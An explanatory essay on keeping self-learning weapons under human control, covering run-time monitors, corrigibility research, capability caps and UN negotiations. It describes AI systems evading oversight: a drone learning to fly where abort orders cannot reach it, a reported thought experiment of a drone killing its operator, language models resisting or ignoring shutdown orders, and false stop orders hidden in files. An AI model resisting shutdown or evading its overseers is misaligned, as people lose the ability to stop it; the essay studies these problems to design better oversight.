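Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, says in *Auto GCAS* that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, probably because the page is older. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions, and says that the F-35 received it in 2019. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It also describes run-time assurance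 as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, so that the system would act only after an alert pilot would have. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead them to do so.

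A weapon's monitor should instead err towards stopping attacks, because civilians may die if it lets a forbidden attack proceed, whereas the army only loses a target if it stops a permitted one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for lift doors, whose designers accept false alarms because failing to detect a person is much worse. But a commander who keeps losing targets to false alarms has the same motive as the pilots to turn the monitor off or loosen its limits. The designers therefore have to decide who may do this and whether it can be done during a mission.

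Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter on the X-62A in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The jet stayed within its position boundary and between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the model simplified how its controls respond. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the filter and the pilot counteracted each other. The flights show that the filter can withstand a determined human pilot, but they did not test it against a learned controller.

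For learned controllers, the harder problem is giving the monitor reliable information. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes NeuroSymLand, a drone-landing system in which a neural network turns sensor data into a symbolic description with probabilities attached. The system checks this description against safety rules before the drone lands. If the network misses a person on the landing site, the system will be applying even flawless rules to a false description.

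### Limits a monitor can check

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes three kinds of measures. The ICRC summarizes them as controls on the weapon's parameters (such as the types of target), controls on the environment where people use it, and human supervision. SIPRI explains that they are meant to reduce or compensate for the unpredictability of autonomous weapons.

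A run-time monitor can enforce part of each family. It can hold the drone inside a box, but it can't keep civilians out of the box. It can block every attack while the link is down, but it can't make an operator pay attention while the link is up. The limits that suit it best depend on quantities an instrument can measure:

| Limit | What the monitor reads | What it does at the limit | What can go wrong |
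|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Position, speed and heading | Turns the drone back | Navigation signals are missing or false |
| Time | A clock | Locks the weapons and sends the drone home | A munition is already in flight |
| Number of engagements | A counter on the release mechanism | Locks the remaining munitions | One munition hits several vehicles |
| Weapon release | Position, height and link status | Keeps the release circuit switched off | The map of forbidden areas is out of date |
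| Self-deactivation | A clock, the battery or the link | Makes the munition harmless | A faulty fuse leaves live explosive on the ground |

Some weapons already in service have limits of this kind. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen points out that the ship-defence guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper fire only at targets within limits that their operators set. He argues that all machine autonomy is bounded in this way, and cites NATO's definition, under which an autonomous system works "within parameters established by programming". A pre-set gun fits this definition well, but a self-evolving weapon would fit it only if the parameters were stored where the weapon could not change them.

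*Certified Control* therefore requires that engineers isolate a monitor from the software it watches and that the monitor's check be sufficient to ensure safety. The safest place for the drone's counter and clock is a separate circuit that controls the power to the release mechanism. If the monitor is instead a file on the computer that the self-evolving drone can rewrite, the drone can change its own limits. Dobrin and Chmiel claim that no part of their ARYA system, including its self-improvement engine, can bypass what they call its "Unfireable Safety Kernel". This is the developers' own description, and an outside tester would most need to examine the claim of isolation.

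Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a boundary at the same time. If it avoids the ground first, it may cross the boundary. People have to rank the limits in advance, or build a monitor that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both.

Holding fire is a simple backup for an attacking drone, and unlike a turn, it needs no room. It works only until the drone releases its munition, so the monitor has to finish its checks before then unless the munition can also abort in flight. No backup is safe in every respect, and for a ship's gun with a missile approaching, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice.

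### Limits a monitor cannot check

No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. An armed man may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals, and the law protects a fighter who has surrendered even if he still wears a uniform. To block attacks on civilians, the monitor would have to recognise people and interpret their actions in context. It would then need the same perception and judgement as the software it checks, and could make the same mistakes.

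Proportionality is even harder to check, because the military advantage of destroying a launcher may be large an hour before an air raid and small the day after. A commander could set a fixed rule, such as forbidding an attack if a camera detects anyone within 50 metres of the target. The monitor could apply the rule, but its camera software would still have to detect the people, and the commander would have judged proportionality before knowing the circumstances.

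A second recogniser can still help if its makers freeze it. Suppose the self-optimising drone may attack only when its current recogniser and a frozen copy of the approved one both accept the target. In the earlier example, learning to ignore cold decoys also pushed a warm lorry's score past the attack threshold. The frozen copy still scores the lorry below the threshold, so the monitor blocks the attack. The drone can still use what it has learned about decoys, because its current recogniser rejects them.

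Under this arrangement, the drone can become more selective but cannot add anything to its targets. If learning has raised the updated recogniser's mistake rate to 3 per cent and the frozen copy's rate is 1 per cent, the drone will wrongly attack at most 1 per cent of the vehicles it should spare. The figure would be 0.03 per cent if the two made their mistakes independently, but recognisers that share training pictures tend to fail on the same vehicles. The drone also can never learn to attack a vehicle that the approved version failed to recognise, which removes one reason for learning in the field.

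The frozen copy checks whether the version officials approved would have attacked the same vehicle, but not whether the attack is lawful. If the approved version mistakes a certain kind of bus for a launcher, the drone can still attack the bus.

If a monitor can't check a limit, engineers can also replace it with a cruder one that the monitor can check. For example, they could forbid any release within 300 metres of a building on the map. Fifty isolated farmhouses would then close up to 14 of the box's 100 square kilometres to attack. The rule would have stopped the drone that learned to favour launchers beside homes, even if nobody understood why it favoured them. It would not protect a family in a tent, because the tent is not on the map.

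### Whether tight limits make learning acceptable

Some engineers let a system keep learning while a monitor contains its mistakes. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues had a backup controller take over when a neural controller proposed something unsafe. They then retrained the neural controller and let it take control again. They tested the method on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining can make the neural controller safer over time without greatly reducing its performance.

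The approach suits tasks in which the monitor's rules can cover all the serious harm. If the rover's only danger is hitting an obstacle and the monitor prevents that, a bad lesson does little more than waste time. Similarly, the example drone could reasonably learn to fly more efficiently inside its box, as long as the monitor also kept it clear of the ground and other aircraft.

Learning what to attack is different, because the drone can stay within every limit and still destroy a bus. In the earlier example, one vehicle in 50 was a real target. If the drone attacks the vehicles it flags until its munitions run out, and learning raises its mistake rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 2.0 to 3.6 with six munitions and from 0.7 to 1.2 with two. Lowering the limit from six munitions to two prevents two-thirds of the wrong attacks, but does not change the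 proportion of attacks that are wrong.

The monitor's record may not reveal the problem. Hobbs and colleagues suggest counting interventions to compare designs. On a learning drone, a rising count would show that the software was reaching its limits more often, but a drone that had begun to attack lorries in the middle of the box would trigger no interventions.

A commander can test whether the limits are tight enough by assuming that the software will make the worst choices the limits allow. In a box with 200 civilian lorries, six munitions could destroy six lorries. If the box contains only air-defence vehicles and their crews, and nobody in it is wounded or surrendering, even the worst choice of target is lawful, and learning is acceptable only for that reason.

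Limits on area and time make it easier to know what is in the box. Suppose it holds no civilians at launch, and one civilian vehicle an hour drives in on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives is 63 per cent during a 60-minute search and 15 per cent during a ten-minute search. A box 2 km on a side has a fifth of the perimeter, so it might get a fifth of the traffic, which would cut the chance over ten minutes to about 3 per cent. The drone could sweep the smaller box in under three minutes, not counting turns.

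Such tight limits also make learning less useful. In ten minutes the drone may encounter one or two targets, too few to learn much from. Learning would help more on long missions, but the commander knows least about who will be in the area during those missions.

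## Whether a self-improving weapon's goals and capability can be limited

A run-time monitor blocks forbidden actions, but it doesn't change the learning software's objective. If the software earns more reward near a limit, it will keep returning there. Engineers would therefore like to limit the software itself, so that it lets operators stop it, keeps its objective while its other parts change, and stays below some level of capability. Most research on these aims concerns simple simulated agents, language models or theoretical machines, and very little concerns weapons.

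### How a learner comes to avoid its operator

Suppose the operator of the self-optimising drone aborts 30 per cent of its attacks, usually because civilians are close to the target. The drone hits its target in every attack that isn't aborted, and the software scores 1 for a hit and 0 for anything else. If the drone approaches through a valley where the radio link is weak, abort orders don't reach it, but the awkward approach makes it miss 5 per cent of its targets.

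| Per 100 attacks | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Aborted | 30 | 0 |
| Hits the operator would have allowed | 70 | 66.5 |
| Hits the operator would have stopped | 0 | 28.5 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The update rule moves each route's score towards its average reward, so the valley route ends up with a higher score. Nobody programmed the software to escape supervision, and it has no concept of an operator. An abort looks the same as a miss in its data. The logged performance improves, but the army gets fewer useful hits and 28 or 29 attacks that should never have happened.

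The software will favour the weak link whenever the share of attacks aborted exceeds the share of hits lost, which is 5 per cent here. A careful operator, who aborts more attacks, therefore creates a stronger incentive to avoid supervision than a careless one. A monitor that forbids attacks without a link would remove most of the gain, although the software might still learn to fly where the link is just good enough to pass the monitor's check but too slow for an abort to arrive in time.

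In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a far more dramatic version of this story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed an operator's approval to strike. When the operator withheld approval, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Many outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

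The thought experiment follows the same logic as the valley example but requires much more of the machine. The software needs only a record of which routes scored higher to choose the valley, whereas attacking the tower would require a model of the world in which towers transmit vetoes, and permission to treat a tower as a target.

### Paying for aborted attacks

An obvious fix is to give the drone some reward, k, for an aborted attack. Let p be the chance that an attack hits if nobody aborts it. The average reward is then 0.7p + 0.3k with a strong link and 0.95p with a weak one, so training favours the strong link if k is above 0.83p. But if k is above p, an aborted attack brings more reward than a completed one, and the software will learn to propose attacks that the operator is likely to stop. k must therefore lie between 0.67 and 0.80 for a target with an 80 per cent chance of a hit,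 but between 0.50 and 0.60 for one with a 60 per cent chance, so no single value suits both.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general version of this for a machine with a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the machine has an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it is too large, the machine has an incentive to get the button pressed. They call a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They require it to shut down when told to, neither prevent nor provoke the order, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job.

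*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had suggested making the machine indifferent to the order to abort. For each aborted attack, the drone's software would receive the same reward it expected from completing the attack, so k would always equal p. The strong link would then be worth p and the valley 0.95p, so the software would no longer have an incentive to hide.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in a variant of this method. One is that an indifferent machine has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to an abort order, because it scores the same with or without an abort. If the self-evolving drone could gain one hit in 10,000 by deleting the code that checks for abort orders, it would delete that code.

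The other fault appears when a machine can arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Its compensation for being shut down is what it would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so the compensation after tails is also 10. The machine therefore values building the arm at 10. Armstrong's variant avoids the first fault, but Soares and colleagues say it still makes a machine act as if it held false beliefs.

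They also rejected the approach in Hamilton's story, which was to add a penalty for each kind of resistance. A penalty leaves the incentive to resist in place and rewards the machine for finding a form of resistance that its designers didn't list. Designers would also have to define "stop" carefully. A drone that cut its engine when ordered to abort could fall on a village, so stopping would have to mean breaking off the attack and circling.

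Later papers claim progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to alter any goal in a way that is supposed to meet four of the five requirements, with an extension meant to make successors obedient. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers proofs for a set of separate objectives, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as ranked in strict order. If obeying an abort order ranks above any number of hits, the drone won't trade its abort code for one hit in 10,000. But Soares and colleagues had warned against making the ability to shut down an absolute priority, because a machine might then use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. A drone with that priority might, for example, never leave the place where its radio worked best.

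The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed machines with no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents this way. The agents collected coins on a grid where pressing a button prolonged the game. They learned to play short and long games about equally often, and Thorstad points out that they would do so even if the long game offered far more coins. He considers this a large sacrifice for safety. The method also wouldn't solve the example drone's problem. An abort ends one attack without shortening the flight, so a drone that didn't care how long it flew would still prefer the valley.

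### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Another remedy leaves the reward unchanged but changes what the software learns from an interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The average reward for going out falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

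Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so that it doesn't appear to be part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning scores a step by the best action available next, even if the robot doesn't take it. Sarsa, another common method, uses the action the robot actually takes next. Q-learning would score the valley route 0.95 and the drone's strong-link route 1.00, because the best action at the end of the strong-link route is to complete the attack. Sarsa would score the strong-link route 0.70, because it counts the times the operator forced the drone to turn away. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so after a small change.

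On a weapon, the guarantee depends on whether the abort changes the drone's action or the outcome of its attack. If the order makes the drone turn away, Q-learning disregards the interruption when it updates its estimates, as intended. If the operator instead disarms a munition after its release, the software records a failed attack, and Q-learning also arrives at 0.70.

A more troubling condition of the proof is that the robot must be able to keep trying every action in every situation, so at first the stop order can't work every time. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the order could fail 10 per cent of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1 per cent after 10,000. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a weapon over a town. The proof also assumes that people have specified the reward correctly.

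Many current systems use policy-gradient learning, which adjusts behaviour directly without first scoring each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes it with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that interruptions can change what the machines in a fleet learn jointly if one server trains them all. A self-evolving drone could also replace Q-learning with another method and lose the guarantee of safe interruptibility. Still, high intelligence does not by itself make a machine resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong showed that even an idealised agent, able to learn in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense.

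### A machine that is unsure what people want

The off-switch game looks for conditions under which a machine would benefit from leaving its switch alone. In the version by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. Let U be the action's value to the person and π(U) the chance that the person lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

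Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The robot does best by waiting if Δ is positive.

Suppose destroying a launcher is worth 10 and destroying a bus is worth −30. The table gives the expected value of each choice when the software calculates an 80 or 99 per cent probability that it has found a launcher.

| How sure the software is | Attack at once | Wait for a perfect operator | Wait for one who is right 90% of the time | Wait for one who guesses |
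|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 4.8 |

When software calculates an 80 per cent chance that its planned action is right, waiting for a competent operator's decision helps a great deal. If the operator is right 90 per cent of the time, the software should act without waiting once that chance exceeds about 96 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some cases, arguing that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

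The argument therefore holds only if the software's confidence is accurate, and learning can make it inaccurate. In the image-classifier tests described earlier, the classifiers' stated confidence ended up far from their actual accuracy. If the drone's software wrongly becomes 99 per cent sure, it has no reason to wait just when it most needs correction. The software could be kept permanently unsure, but according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it becomes inefficient. A fleet of such drones would also overwhelm its operators with proposals.

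Another objection is that the machine may have information the operator lacks. If the drone's camera has a clearer view than the operator's screen, the software may calculate that the operator is likely to be wrong. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that such private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine with another source of information might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the machine must already be trying to serve people, which is an unsolved design problem. Soares and colleagues similarly object that a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug does this best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it handing out drugs.

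### What current AI systems do when told to stop

Philosophers disagree about how often advanced machines would resist human control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats possible human override as a disadvantage to a machine whatever its goal, though it acknowledges corrigible design as the strongest reply. Thorstad is more sceptical that machines would resist, because a machine may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and because an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. He compares such a machine to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told.

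Thorstad's argument is about machines that understand requests and could cause a human catastrophe. The drone in the valley never receives a request, and its software has learned only that one route brings a higher reward than another, so a capacity to respect people's wishes wouldn't help.

Language models do receive requests, but they don't always comply. Thorstad summarises an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0 and 2 per cent in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by giving clearer instructions.

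In a larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop orders into records of software work and let seven current models check whether each order carried a valid digital signature. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of orders, depending on the type of work. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that an order was genuine but carried on, giving unfinished work as the reason.

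Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 per cent. The researchers also hid false stop orders in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none and Fable 5 only one. A weapon would face the same trade-off between obeying real stop orders and rejecting false ones, because an enemy who learned its abort signal would use it. Abort orders therefore need signatures, and a drone needs a rule for when it can't verify one. Breaking off the attack is safer for civilians, although it lets an enemy save some targets by sending false orders.

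These models were working on code, so their percentages don't indicate how a target recogniser would behave. The results are more relevant to language-model agents that propose targets to staff. Biyani and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which leading models undermined human oversight in other ways.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines should sometimes refuse orders, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. In one example, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Designers could allow an attack drone to refuse an order to attack when its camera detects an ambulance, but never to refuse an order to abort.

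### Whether the objective survives the system's own changes

Unlike the self-optimising drone, the self-evolving version can alter its objective. Soares and colleagues set out an argument that a sufficiently capable planner would usually choose not to, because it would judge the change by its present objective, which a future version with a different objective would serve badly. If so, the objective would be stable without any help from engineers, but the machine would have the same reason to resist correction of any mistake in it. A weapon's objective therefore needs to be open to change by people but not by its own software.

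The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, turns this kind of judgement into a procedure. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, surroundings and objective. It makes a change to its code only if it finds a proof that making the change now will earn more expected reward than searching further. If the axioms are true, every change is an improvement by the objective in force at the time. For a drone, someone would have to write axioms for how lorries look in the rain and how enemies behave, and nobody knows how to do that.

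Logic sets another limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a stronger result. Write □P for "the system can prove P". If the system can prove

□P → P,

then it can prove P itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

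Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying programs in 2013. Suppose the drone's software may install a new version only after proving that it will be safe, and the new version will take any action it can prove safe. To approve the new version without examining every future action, the old version must prove that whatever the new one proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem implies that it cannot do this in general if both versions reason from the same axioms. The old version can approve a new version with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

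The obstacle applies when one version has to rely on the reasoning of the next. Engineers can still use a separate, fixed checker to prove one property of each new version. For example, the limits on the drone's two weights in the section on testing guarantee that no permitted version attacks the warm lorry, however the software arrived at its weights.

Where proof is impossible, developers test each change, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers did. Dobrin and Chmiel say that their ARYA system combines such tests with automated proofs. They also list "autonomous goal generation" among its working capabilities, so the checks would have to cover new goals as well as new code.

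Tests can easily miss a changed objective. Suppose the drone replaces "destroy air-defence vehicles" with "keep the box free of radar signals". If every radar in the test scenes is on an air-defence vehicle and no scene includes a generator, both objectives lead to the same attacks, so the new one passes. Even if the objectives lead to different attacks in one scene in 1,000, a test of 500 random scenes has only a 39 per cent chance of including such a scene.

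The risk also builds up over many changes. If each accepted change has a 1 per cent chance of shifting the weapon's objective undetected, the chance of at least one such shift over 80 changes is 55 per cent. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one that people approved, as well as with the previous version. Otherwise 20 successive changes, each raising the mistake rate by a tolerable half a percentage point, could raise it by ten points without failing a test.

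*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) opposes any system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. It also calls even a weapon that only adapts to its surroundings an existential threat if it lacks such oversight. That claim is hard to believe of a drone with six munitions. The case for keeping a weapon's objective fixed is strong without that claim, because an army gains little from letting a weapon choose its own purpose.

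### What a cap on intelligence could mean

A rule that no weapon may exceed a certain intelligence would give engineers nothing to measure. They can, however, limit things that a system's capability depends on:

| Limit | How engineers could enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Put the model's structure in memory that the software can't write to | Better code around the same model |
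| Computing power | Fit a slow chip and cap the time spent on learning | Models that someone trained elsewhere |
| Signed updates | Load only files that carry the developers' digital signature | Mistakes in files that people signed |
| No access to the objective | Calculate the reward on a separate circuit | Errors in the readings behind the reward |
| Capability test before release | Refuse any version that can do tasks on a forbidden list | Abilities that the test fails to bring out |

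Limiting a weapon's computing power restricts how far its software can develop, but has little effect on how badly a simple rule can go wrong. Suppose the drone's chip performs 10 trillion operations a second. Training one of the largest language models takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy the chip for about 32,000 years, so the drone couldn't train one during a one-hour flight. But adjusting two weights takes very little computing, and that was enough to make a warm lorry a target.

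Limiting model size also does not reliably limit capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its score by changing the code around its language model, while the model itself stayed frozen. A cap would have to cover that code and any tools the system can use, as well as the number of weights.

A digital signature is a code that developers calculate from a file with a secret key. If anyone changes a single weight, the code no longer matches and the drone rejects the file. If this rule covers all the drone's software, the drone is a pre-set task system. To let it learn, engineers must exempt some weights, and the list of exemptions defines exactly what the drone may change. The drone must also reject old signed versions, or an enemy could reinstall one with a known fault. A signature proves who approved a file, but they may not have tested it properly.

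Keeping the reward on a separate circuit stops the software from rewriting its objective, but the circuit depends on sensors. If burning lorries look like burning launchers on camera, the reward will be wrong however well engineers protect the formula.

A capability test lets people reject a version before it enters service. For the drone, forbidden capabilities might include recognising individual people or planning attacks beyond the end of the mission. The main weakness is that failing a test once doesn't prove that a system lacks the ability. The first Darwin Gödel Machine would have scored 20 per cent on a test, although the same language model could support a score of 50 per cent. Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that Biyani and colleagues tried to reduce by using records of real work.

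A capability test also works only if people act on a bad result. A weapons programme in wartime would have a strong reason to release the tested version anyway.

### Whether anyone can prove a system safe

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program could reliably decide whether any given program will harm people. They built on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop or run for ever.

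No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would do harm. Assume that running a program T does no harm in itself. A new program could run T and then, if T stops, do something harmful. The new program would be harmful exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm checker could be used to determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

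The proof is sound but has narrower implications for weapons than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no checker can give the right answer for every possible program, which leaves open proving particular programs safe or restricting designers to programs that a checker can handle. If the drone's software has a fixed number of steps and no loops that could run forever, a checker can establish that it always finishes. The limits on the drone's two weights allow a similar proof.

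A checker can also reject every program it can't prove safe. This excludes some harmless programs, but it avoids the problem that Turing showed to be unsolvable in general. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users load into its core, rejecting any that its verifier can't show will finish and stay within their permitted memory.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state, as some critics of the undecidability argument point out. This has little practical value because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Useful proofs therefore depend on the system having a simple design.

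The more serious difficulty for a weapon, which also affects run-time monitors, is that engineers can state an area limit precisely but not a ban on harming civilians. A verified drone could therefore satisfy every property that engineers had proved and still attack a bus carrying civilians.

Restricting the design affects self-evolving weapons most. Software that may adopt any structure can become a program that the checker cannot handle. Limiting it to structures that pass the check still lets it redesign itself, but more slowly and within a range that people chose. An army that wants these guarantees has to give up the unrestricted redesign that would most distinguish a self-evolving weapon from the weapons it already has.

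## What states have agreed and what they dispute

No treaty requires an army to make that choice. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict each kind of weapon through a separate protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. They have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on measures for keeping people in control of them, but they have not agreed that any of this should be binding.

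### China's five traits

China has proposed a ban that mentions learning explicitly. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

- Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
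- Impossibility of termination: once it starts, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

The fifth trait is close to what this text calls self-evolution, but it depends on what people expected. If one army foresaw what its drone would learn and another didn't, the same learning would count as evolution only for the second. China itself asks for more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

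The ban would cover only weapons with all five traits. In the table, the example drone's radio link is jammed for the whole flight, which is the least favourable case for it.

| Trait | Landmine | "Terminator" drones near Bakhmut, as reported | Example drone, pre-set | Example drone, self-optimising | Example drone, self-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
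| No human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | Yes | Nearly | No | No | No |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | No | Unlikely | Yes |

No system in the table has all five traits. The ban would not cover the ten drones that reportedly killed whatever they detected near Bakhmut, because they didn't learn. Nor would it cover the drone that adds generators to its targets, because that drone still doesn't attack most of what it detects. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by removing whichever trait is cheapest to remove. For example, it could add a timer that shuts the weapon down after an hour, which is arguably a way to terminate it.

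The fourth trait means the ban would add little to existing law. International humanitarian law (IHL) already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so no army may lawfully use a weapon with all five traits today. A new protocol could still go further by forbidding states to make or sell such weapons. China's suggested model, the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, bans their transfer as well as use.

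China's two categories also leave a gap. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and nobody can suspend the jammed drone, so it isn't acceptable. It isn't unacceptable either, because it doesn't have all five traits, and China doesn't explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category.

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako argues that this threshold excludes a wide range of systems, many of which China is developing. He notes that China kept the threshold unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions.

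Neither of the two passages China could cite from its working paper answers the criticism that its definition is narrow. The first introduces the traits with the words "should include but not limited to", which leaves the list open, but if a weapon must have every trait on the list to be banned, adding a trait makes the ban narrower. The second calls for regulation of all acceptable weapons, with training for the people who develop and use them, but China would leave the specific measures to each country.

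### The clause on machine learning

The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) focused on what a weapon may change about its mission. The group's *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025, lists measures that states should take to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One is to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

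The draft doesn't define "mission parameters", but the term probably includes the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements mentioned in the measure just before it. A recogniser's weights are not among these, but changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the types of target. After the self-optimising drone learned from two cold decoys to rely on heat, a warm lorry became a target, although nobody had edited the mission.

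"Significantly" is just as open to interpretation. In the earlier example, learning raised the drone's mistake rate from 1 to 3 per cent. One government could call that significant because the number of vehicles wrongly flagged had tripled, while another could call it insignificant because accuracy had fallen by only two percentage points.

The hardest term to interpret may be "human intervention". If it means that a person must approve each change, the clause bars weapons from making any significant change to themselves on their own. If officials need only approve a range of changes before launch, a drone with fixed limits on its two weights would satisfy the clause, even though nobody is involved while it learns.

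The draft says states "should" take these measures, so a weapon that breaches the clause is not automatically banned. The most relevant of the draft's separate prohibitions forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The draft also calls for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

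UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts between December and the final report. The group adopted that report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

The clause on learning almost certainly survived as paragraph 36(d). According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record a few hours before the adoption that it understood 36(d) not to rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Türkiye would have had no reason to say so unless the paragraph restricted changes to those parameters.

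The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had described his latest changes a day earlier, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with unreliable paragraph numbers. He said he had split one measure in two. If it was the first measure, the clause on learning would have moved from third place to fourth, which fits Türkiye's numbering. He called his changes to the fourth measure mainly stylistic and said he now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous.

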